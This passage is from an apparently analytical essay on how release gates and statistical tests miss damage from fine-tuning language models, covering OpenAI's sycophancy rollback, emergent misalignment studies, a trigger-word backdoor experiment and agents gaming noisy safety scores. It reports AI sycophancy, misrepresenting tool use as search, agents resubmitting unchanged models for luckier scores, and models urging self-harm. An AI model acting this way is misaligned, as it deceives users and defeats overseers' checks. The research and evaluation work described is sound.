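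OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had doubts they couldn't quantify. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That seems right in hindsight. What OpenAI should have done with only the information it had is less clear, because testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI gives no figures on this. Still, the company could have delayed the launch by a few days to measure what worried the testers, for example by comparing how the old and new versions responded to the same few hundred prompts in which users say something false or propose something rash.

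The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looks, because training had rewarded the model for the kind of answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test used thumbs-up as one of its measures. If the training worked at all, that measure should have improved whether the answers had become better or merely more flattering. The other A/B measures may have had a similar weakness, because people often prefer a flattering answer when they see two side by side and may use a flattering chatbot more. In terms of the checkpoint calculation, this is a measured gain with a positive *r*. A good thumbs-up result was therefore weak evidence about whether the model had become sycophantic, and a very good one might have been a reason to look more closely. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem, and that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

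The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early feedback from users over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had a problem the launch checks had missed. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

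OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to:

- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- offer some updates to volunteers first;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
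- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The earlier statement added a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback in training.

These were standing launch checks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had registered criteria and thresholds for this update. The case is therefore evidence about unmeasured axes, not about a preregistered gate failing. Registering the same checks in advance would not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy. Doing so might also have given staff less reason to discuss the testers' doubts.

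### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI has since published scores for sycophancy, but it doesn't seem to have published the score at which it would stop a launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, gives the then-current GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the chat model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The section on sycophancy gives no pass mark or explanation of what would have happened if the scores had been worse.

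OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model trained this way can learn to avoid what the grader penalises while staying sycophantic in ways it doesn't penalise. If the same grader also produced the published scores, the result on the fixed conversations has a weakness similar to that of the April 2025 A/B test. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is better evidence, but it also depends on who or what graded the answers.

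Later reports don't settle the matter. The table of contents of OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists sections on hallucinations, bias and mental health but none on sycophancy. A bad published score also doesn't necessarily block a launch. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers on a deliberately difficult set of prompts about gore fell from 0.867 for the previous model to 0.703, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model and noted that it restricts such content further for users it believes are under 18. OpenAI may have an internal minimum below 0.703, but outsiders can't tell.

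When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it had not yet built evaluations for two other axes: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and responses to delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of later running them on the August version.

| Axis | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
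| Lowest of the 11 other categories | 0.653 | 0.706 |

The scores are the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's rules. The two axes without a test at launch had the two lowest scores in August, as one would expect if developers mostly fix what they measure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and the new tests may have been harder than the old ones. The addendum also has no scores for any model before GPT-5, so we don't know whether either low score was a regression.

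A stranger behaviour, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a later reasoning model. The model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations it studied from August 2025 to March 2026. A later analysis concluded that replaying old conversations with the new model would have exposed the problem before release. Sycophancy was at least in the Model Spec, but it is hard to see how anyone writing a list of criteria would have thought of calculator hacking.

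### No known case with a registered gate

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published case in which a formally registered gate passed a fine-tuned model that someone later showed to have got worse elsewhere. Li's classifier passed its gate, but nobody has reported what it lost relative to its base model. The three first-stage gates in *Located but Not Releasable* all failed, so none of them could be a false pass. OpenAI preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, but attached no rule for blocking the release.

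The closest parallel is another result from So and colleagues. The agent had access to notes containing login details, some of which belonged to other people, and four overlapping safeguards were meant to stop it from using the wrong ones. When one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another makes almost no detectable difference. In one run, a gate that checked for new harm as well as completed tasks accepted three deletions in a row. The agent then misused someone else's login details in 2.5% of runs with the model the gate had tested, and in 57.5% with a weaker model given the same instructions.

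The gate's result was correct, because the agent was still safe with its current model, but the gate had no criterion for how many safeguards could fail before the agent became dangerous. However, the experiment changed written instructions rather than weights, and most of its runs tested deletions proposed on purpose to find out which ones a gate would accept. It shows that fixed gates can accept this kind of loss, but not how often they do so in practice.

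The lack of a published case is weak evidence that such passes are rare. Registered gates for fine-tuned models are new, and many companies keep their release criteria private. Someone would also have to test a model on axes outside its gate after it had passed, and publish the result. The developer has little reason to do that with a model it has just released, and outsiders often lack access to the base model needed for comparison.

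## What fine-tuning changes outside its target

The calculations above assumed the model was already damaged. How much they matter depends on how often fine-tuning does damage outside its target and whether the people writing the gate could have guessed where to look.

### Refusals after harmless training

The best-known early evidence concerns refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets that anyone might use to make a model more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of ordinary instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to follow instructions about images. Before and after one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded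 the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers used before and after training.

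The damage was uneven across categories, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker ones in both models and with every dataset. A refusal test made up of questions about violence would probably have understated the loss. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its level before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better.

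Qi and colleagues also damaged models on purpose. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful exchanges in which the request included three "magic words", and on 100 refusals of requests without those words. The model's harmfulness rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 1.8% to 4.2%, but when the requests included the magic words, it was 63.3%. A gate that tested only ordinary requests and allowed a rate of up to 5% would have passed this model.

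### Smaller and less regular losses in 2026

Later research makes the effect of harmless training look less regular. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, complain that researchers in this field choose their training settings almost arbitrarily. For example, the teams behind SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, adapted different layers of their models, trained at different speeds and for different lengths of time, asked different harmful questions and used different judges. If one method seems to work better, any of these choices could be the reason.

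Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings with the best task accuracy, as a developer would, and then measuring the safety of that version. They fine-tuned four small chat models with low-rank adapters on five harmless datasets, trying four adapter settings for each pairing of model and dataset. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the data. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, using one judge for harmful content and another for whether the model had complied. They also measured how coherent the answers were.

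Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. For these, the table shows the share of answers from each model's most accurate version that the first judge, Llama Guard, classified as harmful.

| Model | Before training | Maths problems (GSM8k) | Science with reasoning (Science10k) | Multiple-choice science (ARC) | True/false questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
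| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The rate fell in 5 of the 16 cases and rose by less than 2 points in 7 others. The two largest rises both followed training on ARC, where the correct answer is a single letter, and they are probably misleading. The models had learned to give such short answers to everything, including harmful requests, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe. Similarly, after training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE" to a murderer who wanted help destroying evidence, and the judge marked this as unsafe too. These models had certainly got worse, in that they could no longer hold a conversation.

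Even the direction of a change could depend on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one benchmark and more on another. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness often fell between the first and last epochs while compliance with harmful requests rose.

Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered, while accuracy on the task kept improving. Qi and colleagues trained for only one epoch by default, so they may have measured safety near its lowest point, although they used the recommended settings for Llama 2. The newer study covers only adapters, English prompts and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

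Protecting safety can also lower accuracy. SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter's changes to the weights so that they stay closer to the direction in which safety training moved the model. With Llama-3.2-1B and the science-reasoning data, the safest version reduced harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. With Qwen-3-8B and the same data, SafeLoRA made both measures worse.

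### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the models in this research encouraged users to harm themselves, declared that AI should enslave humans and made sexist remarks. Most teams would think to test refusals, but few would have thought to look for this change. The result surprised the experts Betley's team surveyed before publishing.

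The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues gives the original rates for fine-tuned GPT-4o as 20% on questions the researchers had selected and 5.7% on questions they had preregistered. A "jailbroken" GPT-4o, trained to go along with harmful requests, had nearly the same rate on the preregistered questions, 5.2%. The commenter concludes that the original evidence for broad misalignment is weak.

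Models with similar rates can still behave differently. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a jailbroken model goes along with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned one can refuse them and still give alarming answers to open-ended questions. An emergently misaligned model might well have met the invented support assistant's criterion of refusing 98% of harmful requests.

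Betley and colleagues also trained control models, some on secure code and some on insecure code presented as educational. The model trained on insecure code without that framing gave misaligned answers more often than these controls. Training on code, even code with security flaws, was therefore not enough to cause the change, so the apparent purpose of the code seems to matter.

The first open-weight version was hard to study. Qwen-Coder-32B, trained on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33%. The ordinary chat version of the same model didn't become misaligned at all. Turner and colleagues got a much stronger effect by training on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. They asked eight open-ended questions and counted an answer as misaligned if a GPT-4o judge scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Up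 to 40% of answers were misaligned by this measure, and about 99% were coherent.

All nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned to some degree. Llama-1B reached a misalignment rate of 9%, and the Gemma models were noticeably more resistant. Full fine-tuning of Qwen-14B produced rates of up to 36%, so the effect doesn't depend on adapters. A single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on one layer of Qwen-14B was still enough to produce rates between 9.5% and 21.5%.

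The same commenter objects that these experiments made the effect easier to get, because bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is. Turner and colleagues reply that a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then suggests murdering a husband has still generalised a long way. I think the commenter has a point about how surprising the result is, but a medical benchmark would miss the murder suggestion either way.

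*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a different interpretation, that the fine-tuning broke the restraints OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o and left something closer to a raw text predictor that imitates people on the internet. The researchers retrained the model and asked what it would do as ruler of the world. It proposed compulsory kindness and a network of empathy centres. When a Muslim user asked about God, it answered as though it were a Muslim itself. The researchers then collected 100 responses to each of several prompts from this model and from ordinary GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o judge how human each one seemed. GPT-4o rated the retrained model's responses as far more human.

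This fits the idea of lost restraints, but it doesn't rule out misalignment. In a reply, one of the original paper's authors points out that the test left out the control models. If the model trained on secure code also sounds more human, sounding human can't explain why only the other model gives harmful answers. The critics acknowledge that the secure-code model lost coherence without becoming misaligned, and that their idea doesn't explain why training on "evil" numbers has a similar effect.

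On either interpretation, training on code made the model's answers worse on subjects that no coding benchmark covers. The dispute matters more for deciding what to test next. If the model lost its restraints, the effect should show up in many kinds of conversation, but if it gained a general tendency towards harmful answers, testers would need to ask it about power, money and other people.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) gives a reason why the change spreads. A model can learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but the researchers had to add a penalty to the training to achieve this. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small changes in the model, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

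It is unclear how often harmless data makes a model misaligned, partly because the usual scoring counts too many answers as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B appeared misaligned after training on several ordinary datasets, but when the authors read the answers behind this result, many didn't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that research on misalignment, deception and sycophancy often reads too much into vague concepts and fragile experiments.

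Even training meant to cause misalignment sometimes barely changes the misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models after such training. All eight became less coherent, but in one case the misalignment rate rose only from 0.135 to 0.137, although the training had worked normally. Each combination was trained only once, so it is unclear whether a second run would have produced the same result.

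### Why an average can't clear a particular model

Most of these experiments use a handful of models that researchers trained themselves. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 213 adapters that people had shared on Hugging Face, a public library of models. Of these, 121 were for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. Judging by their names, the adapters had purposes ranging from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its base model 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, and another model scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

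In many categories, the average fine-tune became riskier. Qwen's increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On copyright, both model families became safer on average. But in many categories, the standard deviation across fine-tunes was larger than the average shift.

Suppose, as an invented example, that fine-tuning raises the risk score in one category by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the shifts follow a bell curve. With 121 independent fine-tunes, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. But 95% of individual fine-tunes would fall between about −0.5 and 0.7. Roughly a quarter would become riskier by more than 0.3 points, and over a third would become safer. Testing thousands more fine-tunes would narrow the interval for the average but not the spread among individual fine-tunes. A company can use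 the average to decide which categories deserve the most questions, but it still has to test its own model.

The sample isn't a clean measure of side effects. Some of the adapters come from safety training, at least one appears to copy Betley's insecure-code experiment, and 17 of the Qwen adapters are checkpoints from one group's related training runs. Some shifts may also be noise. The politics category has only 20 prompts, so one answer moving from 1 to 3 changes its average by 0.1, more than the 0.08 that Yoshida and colleagues count as a change.

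Many fine-tunes changed little. The paper doesn't report their share, but its results allow an estimate. A baseline that always guessed the most common label was right in 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the model family and the test data. Its accuracy was the same with five labels ("slightly riskier", "substantially riskier" and so on) as with three ("riskier", "unchanged", "safer"). The most common label is therefore almost certainly "largely unchanged", the only one that doesn't merge with another when five labels become three. This means that about half of the combinations of fine-tune and category stayed within 0.08 points of the base model. The same total would result if every fine-tune had changed in half of its categories, so it doesn't show that half the fine-tunes were unchanged throughout.

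Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether models can report their own shifts. Without special training, the Qwen fine-tunes named the right direction 12.9% of the time and the Gemma fine-tunes 29.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because an answer counted only if it contained exactly one of five set labels, which the published questions don't list.

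The researchers then trained an extra adapter to produce such reports, using the measured shifts of 172 other fine-tunes. The results below are for their best version, tested on fine-tunes that were not in its training data.

| Test | Qwen self-reports | Qwen, always "unchanged" | Gemma self-reports | Gemma, always "unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 72.6% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
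| New categories | 56.3% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The new categories come closest to testing an axis that nobody listed, and on them Gemma's reports were barely more accurate than a fixed answer. The adapter can also write a longer account of what changed, which may suggest where to test, but a company would be unwise to count a model's own report as a pass.

### Forgetting other subjects

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose some of its earlier knowledge. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on questions from the US medical licensing exam and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They ran 11 experiments and scored each subject separately.

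The rank of the adapter, which sets how complex a change it can make to the weights, had the strongest effect on forgetting. Narula and colleagues report that when the ratio of the rank *r* to a dimension *d* was below about 1, the model forgot all subjects to a similar degree. At higher ratios, forgetting depended on how close a subject was to medicine.

A gate based only on an overall score can easily miss forgetting that is concentrated in a few subjects. If a model lost 20 points in one subject and nothing in the other 56, its average across subjects would fall by only 0.35 points, far below the support assistant's limit of 2 points.

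Replay, which mixes material unrelated to the new task into the training, reduced forgetting. The forgetting score was 0.352 without replay, 0.142 with 100 real examples and 0.070 with 100 "endogenous" ones, presumably written by the model itself. Accuracy on the medical questions stayed about the same, at 78.0%, 77.5% and 78.5%. So two models with nearly identical scores on the target task can have forgetting scores that differ fivefold. The findings are preliminary, since they come from one model and one medical dataset, and the researchers list four validation checks they have not yet done.

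*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that a model trained on clinical guidelines forgot more with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. Its average score across five unrelated benchmarks fell by 6.0 points with an adapter. With full fine-tuning, it fell by 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data. The adapter also learned less about the guidelines. Earlier research had found that adapters both learn less and forget less, and people often assume they forget less because they change less of the model. Given these conflicting results, a team can't rely on the choice of method to preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning.

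### Which changes the training data would have predicted

Someone who read the training data carefully could have predicted several of these changes. A model trained only on one-letter answers will probably learn to answer in one letter. Training on helpful answers with no refusals may weaken refusals. Fraud and cyberattacks are sensible categories to check first, since they were weak points both in Qi's experiments and among the Qwen fine-tunes. Narrow training on medicine may make a model worse at other subjects. The support assistant's habit of agreeing with customers was visible in the replies it learned from.

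The fine-tuning data alone is often not enough to predict the size of a change, or even its direction. The same insecure code misaligned Qwen's coding model but not its chat model, and the same maths problems made Qwen-3-4B much safer and Llama-3.1-8B slightly less safe. Information about the base model may help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But this method needs the test questions, so it can't suggest new ones.

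Even a careful reader of the training data would not have predicted some changes. The experts whom Betley's team surveyed didn't foresee emergent misalignment, although the code was plainly insecure. In a more extreme case, which Betley's co-author Owain Evans discussed in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the data itself looked harmless. Evans's team trained a model on Adolf Hitler's preferences, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer, and the model began to identify as him. According to the programme's summary, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

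## Why no detected regression is not proof of no regression

The support assistant's gate did include general knowledge, and the model passed this check because its measured loss was 0.6 points against a limit of 2. But if the benchmark has only 400 questions, that is a net loss of two or three questions. Another 400 questions of the same kind might have shown a loss of 3 points or a gain of 1. Whether the model passes then depends on how the gate accounts for chance, and there are three common rules for this.

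### Who has to prove what

Under a significance rule, a model fails only if its loss is statistically significant, which here means that the 95% interval for the change lies entirely below zero. (The method used to compute such an interval captures the true change in 95% of repeated tests.) Under a point-estimate rule, which the company used, a model fails if the measured loss exceeds the limit. Under a non-inferiority rule, a model passes only if the interval contains no loss larger than the limit, called the non-inferiority margin. Drug trials use this rule for treatments that are cheaper or gentler than the standard one and need only be nearly as effective.

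The table shows how often a model would pass under each rule when the limit is 2 points. These rates apply if both versions answer the same questions and fine-tuning changes whether the answer is right on 10% of them.

| True loss | Questions | Significance rule | Point-estimate rule | Non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 98% | 90% | 24% |
| None | 4,000 | 98% | Over 99% | 98% |
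| 1 point | 400 | 91% | 74% | 9% |
| 1 point | 4,000 | 48% | 98% | 52% |
| 3 points | 400 | 53% | 26% | Under 1% |
| 3 points | 4,000 | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

Under the significance rule, whoever suspects damage has to prove it. A 400-question test would miss a 3-point loss more than half the time, so a developer who wants a pass has a reason to keep the test small. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer has to prove that any damage is tolerable. A small test then lowers the developer's chance of a pass, because even an undamaged model passes it only 24% of the time. The point-estimate rule puts the burden of proof on neither side, and a model that has lost exactly 2 points passes half the time, regardless of the number of questions.

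With a large test, the significance rule errs in the other direction. The company would accept a loss of 1 point, but with 4,000 questions the rule fails about half of the models that have lost that much. *NOLLI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, includes real cases where the two rules disagree. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's margin of 10.

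Whether a model passes often depends on which rule the gate uses. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a version compressed to run more cheaply. In 69% of the comparisons involving older compression methods and 78% of those involving newer ones, the difference was not significant, but the data couldn't rule out a difference of 2 points or more. These comparisons would all pass a significance rule but fail an equivalence test, which is a non-inferiority test run in both directions.

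### What 400 questions can show

Suppose the company gave each version of the assistant its own random sample of 400 questions. The 95% interval then extends on either side of the measured change by

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions in each sample. With scores of 64.0% and 63.4%, this comes to 6.7 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.1.

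Giving both versions the same questions removes much of this uncertainty, because a hard sample is hard for both. Only the questions on which the two versions get different marks then matter. If *f* is the share of such questions and *d* is the measured change, the interval extends by

1.96 × √[(*f* − *d*²)/*n*].

When *f* is 10%, the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 2.5. The assistant easily passes the significance rule but fails the non-inferiority rule, because a loss of more than 2 points is still plausible.

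*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests for a loss using only the questions on which the two versions get different marks. For the assistant that leaves about 40 questions, of which 21 went from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. If fine-tuning had made no difference to overall accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 21 or more of the 40 would go from right to wrong 44% of the time. On a larger set of benchmarks, the same test gave a probability of about 2 in 100,000 for a compressed Llama model that had lost 0.79 points.

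Since only changed answers affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They cut one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose answers did change. This makes sense for compression but is riskier for fine-tuning, which may change answers that compression does not.

Pairing is possible only if someone keeps the result for each question and can match it across versions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems but hadn't linked them across conditions, so it had to base one equivalence test on the averages of three runs. Singh found leaderboard entries where the original model and its compressed version had answered entirely different questions, which nobody could tell from the published scores.

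### How many questions would be enough

A company planning a non-inferiority test has to choose two error rates. Suppose it wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a model whose true loss equals the margin, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing a model with no true loss. If *m* is the margin, each version must answer about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

questions with separate samples, or

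*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f*/*m*²

with shared ones. The first number in the brackets corresponds to the 2.5% and the second to the 80%. For a score of 64%, the formulas give these numbers:

| Margin | Separate samples | Same questions, 10% of marks change | Same questions, 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36,000 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 9,000 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 4,000 | 870 | 1,700 |
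| 5 points | 1,400 | 310 | 630 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The table's figures also apply only if fine-tuning did no harm at all. If the assistant's true loss is 0.6 points, the test has to distinguish 0.6 from 2 instead of 0 from 2, which takes 4,000 paired questions instead of 2,000.

Singh uses the same calculation but accepts a 5% chance of passing a model at the margin, which would reduce the 2,000 to about 1,500. For a given margin, the number of questions needed depends on the share of marks that compression changes, not on the benchmark's difficulty. At a margin of 2 points, GPQA, a very hard science test, typically needs 749 questions because compression changes about 5% of marks, while the easier MMLU needs 2,164 because it changes about 14%. A team shouldn't copy these figures for a fine-tuned model. It can run a few hundred questions on an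 early version and use the share of marks that change as *f*.

### Setting the margin

Like any other threshold, the margin has to be set before the results are known. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of choosing a round number. The company's 2-point margin looks like a round number. The company could have based it on how many more wrong answers per thousand it was willing to give customers.

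Published claims rarely state a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none set a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". It is also easy to mistake a result for a margin. Singh at first used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, then withdrew the analysis because nobody had set those numbers as limits. With a single margin of 2 points for all the claims, the number that rested on too few questions fell from four to one.

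Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can still report their results honestly. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after seeing the results. All five comparisons met it, and the paper labelled the finding exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reported the smallest margin its data could support. For the support assistant, that would be 3.7 points, which would be useful to a customer who can tolerate a loss of 4, even though the company's own limit was 2.

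### Ten repaired models with the same side effect

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a significance rule as a gate on a large scale. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten safety problems out of small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
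- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection);
- power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- social bias and privacy violations.

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. On each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

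Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, data and reasoning. The system froze the paper before any results existed and later published it with the results, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale to fit the score. Monitoring models checked the code for forbidden data and for differences from the paper.

For all ten safety problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns, while a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better on almost every problem and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1 and the score for deception from 7.5 to 5.7. The methods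 also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The gate was meant to check that these repairs didn't damage the models' general abilities. It used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

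All ten reported methods passed the gate, but all ten lowered the IFEval score. On five of the problems, the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues explain that with these sample sizes the gate misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and that it "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The abstract, however, describes capability as largely preserved.

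Part of the problem is comparing two separate confidence intervals. At a score of 70% on 200 questions, each interval extends 6.4 points either way, so the two stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 12.7 points. An interval for the difference would exclude zero at 9.0 points, even with separate samples. The researchers used the same prompts for both versions, so they could have detected even smaller differences with a paired test. In such a test, a 9.5-point drop on IFEval would have been significant unless the two versions' marks differed on nearly half of the 200 prompts, about as many as one would expect from two unrelated models.

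All ten scores fell, which is also stronger evidence of a regression than any one result alone. If the repairs had no effect on IFEval, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The real probability is higher because the runs shared the same prompts and only five target models, but luck is still a poor explanation. The gate evaluated each method separately, so it couldn't account for this pattern.

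The samples were small because the agents submitted 1,601 methods and the researchers wanted the whole gate to run within minutes on one processor. They could have kept the quick gate for screening and put only the ten finalists through a larger test. If 20% of marks changed, a test with about 630 prompts would have an 80% chance of showing that an undamaged model had lost less than 5 points. Some of the finalists would almost certainly have failed that larger test.

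A separate limit on refusing harmless requests did reject some methods in a follow-up on jailbreaks, where the researchers scored each team of agents on a single benchmark. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones, because refusing more requests raises the safety score. The winning methods barely helped on benchmarks the teams hadn't trained for. In a similar test on prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% of it on a third.

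Higher benchmark scores didn't always mean better behaviour in the Petri audits either. On deception, the method in the middle of the benchmark ranking did as well as the winner. Another near the bottom scored 8.1, which was worse than no training, although it had counted as a small improvement on the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every problem, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after a test, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. In 26 of the 39 methods excluded for cheating, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

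In a final experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A method failed if it significantly worsened any of the ten problems, so a method that caused a loss too small for the audit to detect could pass here too.

### Averages that hide losses

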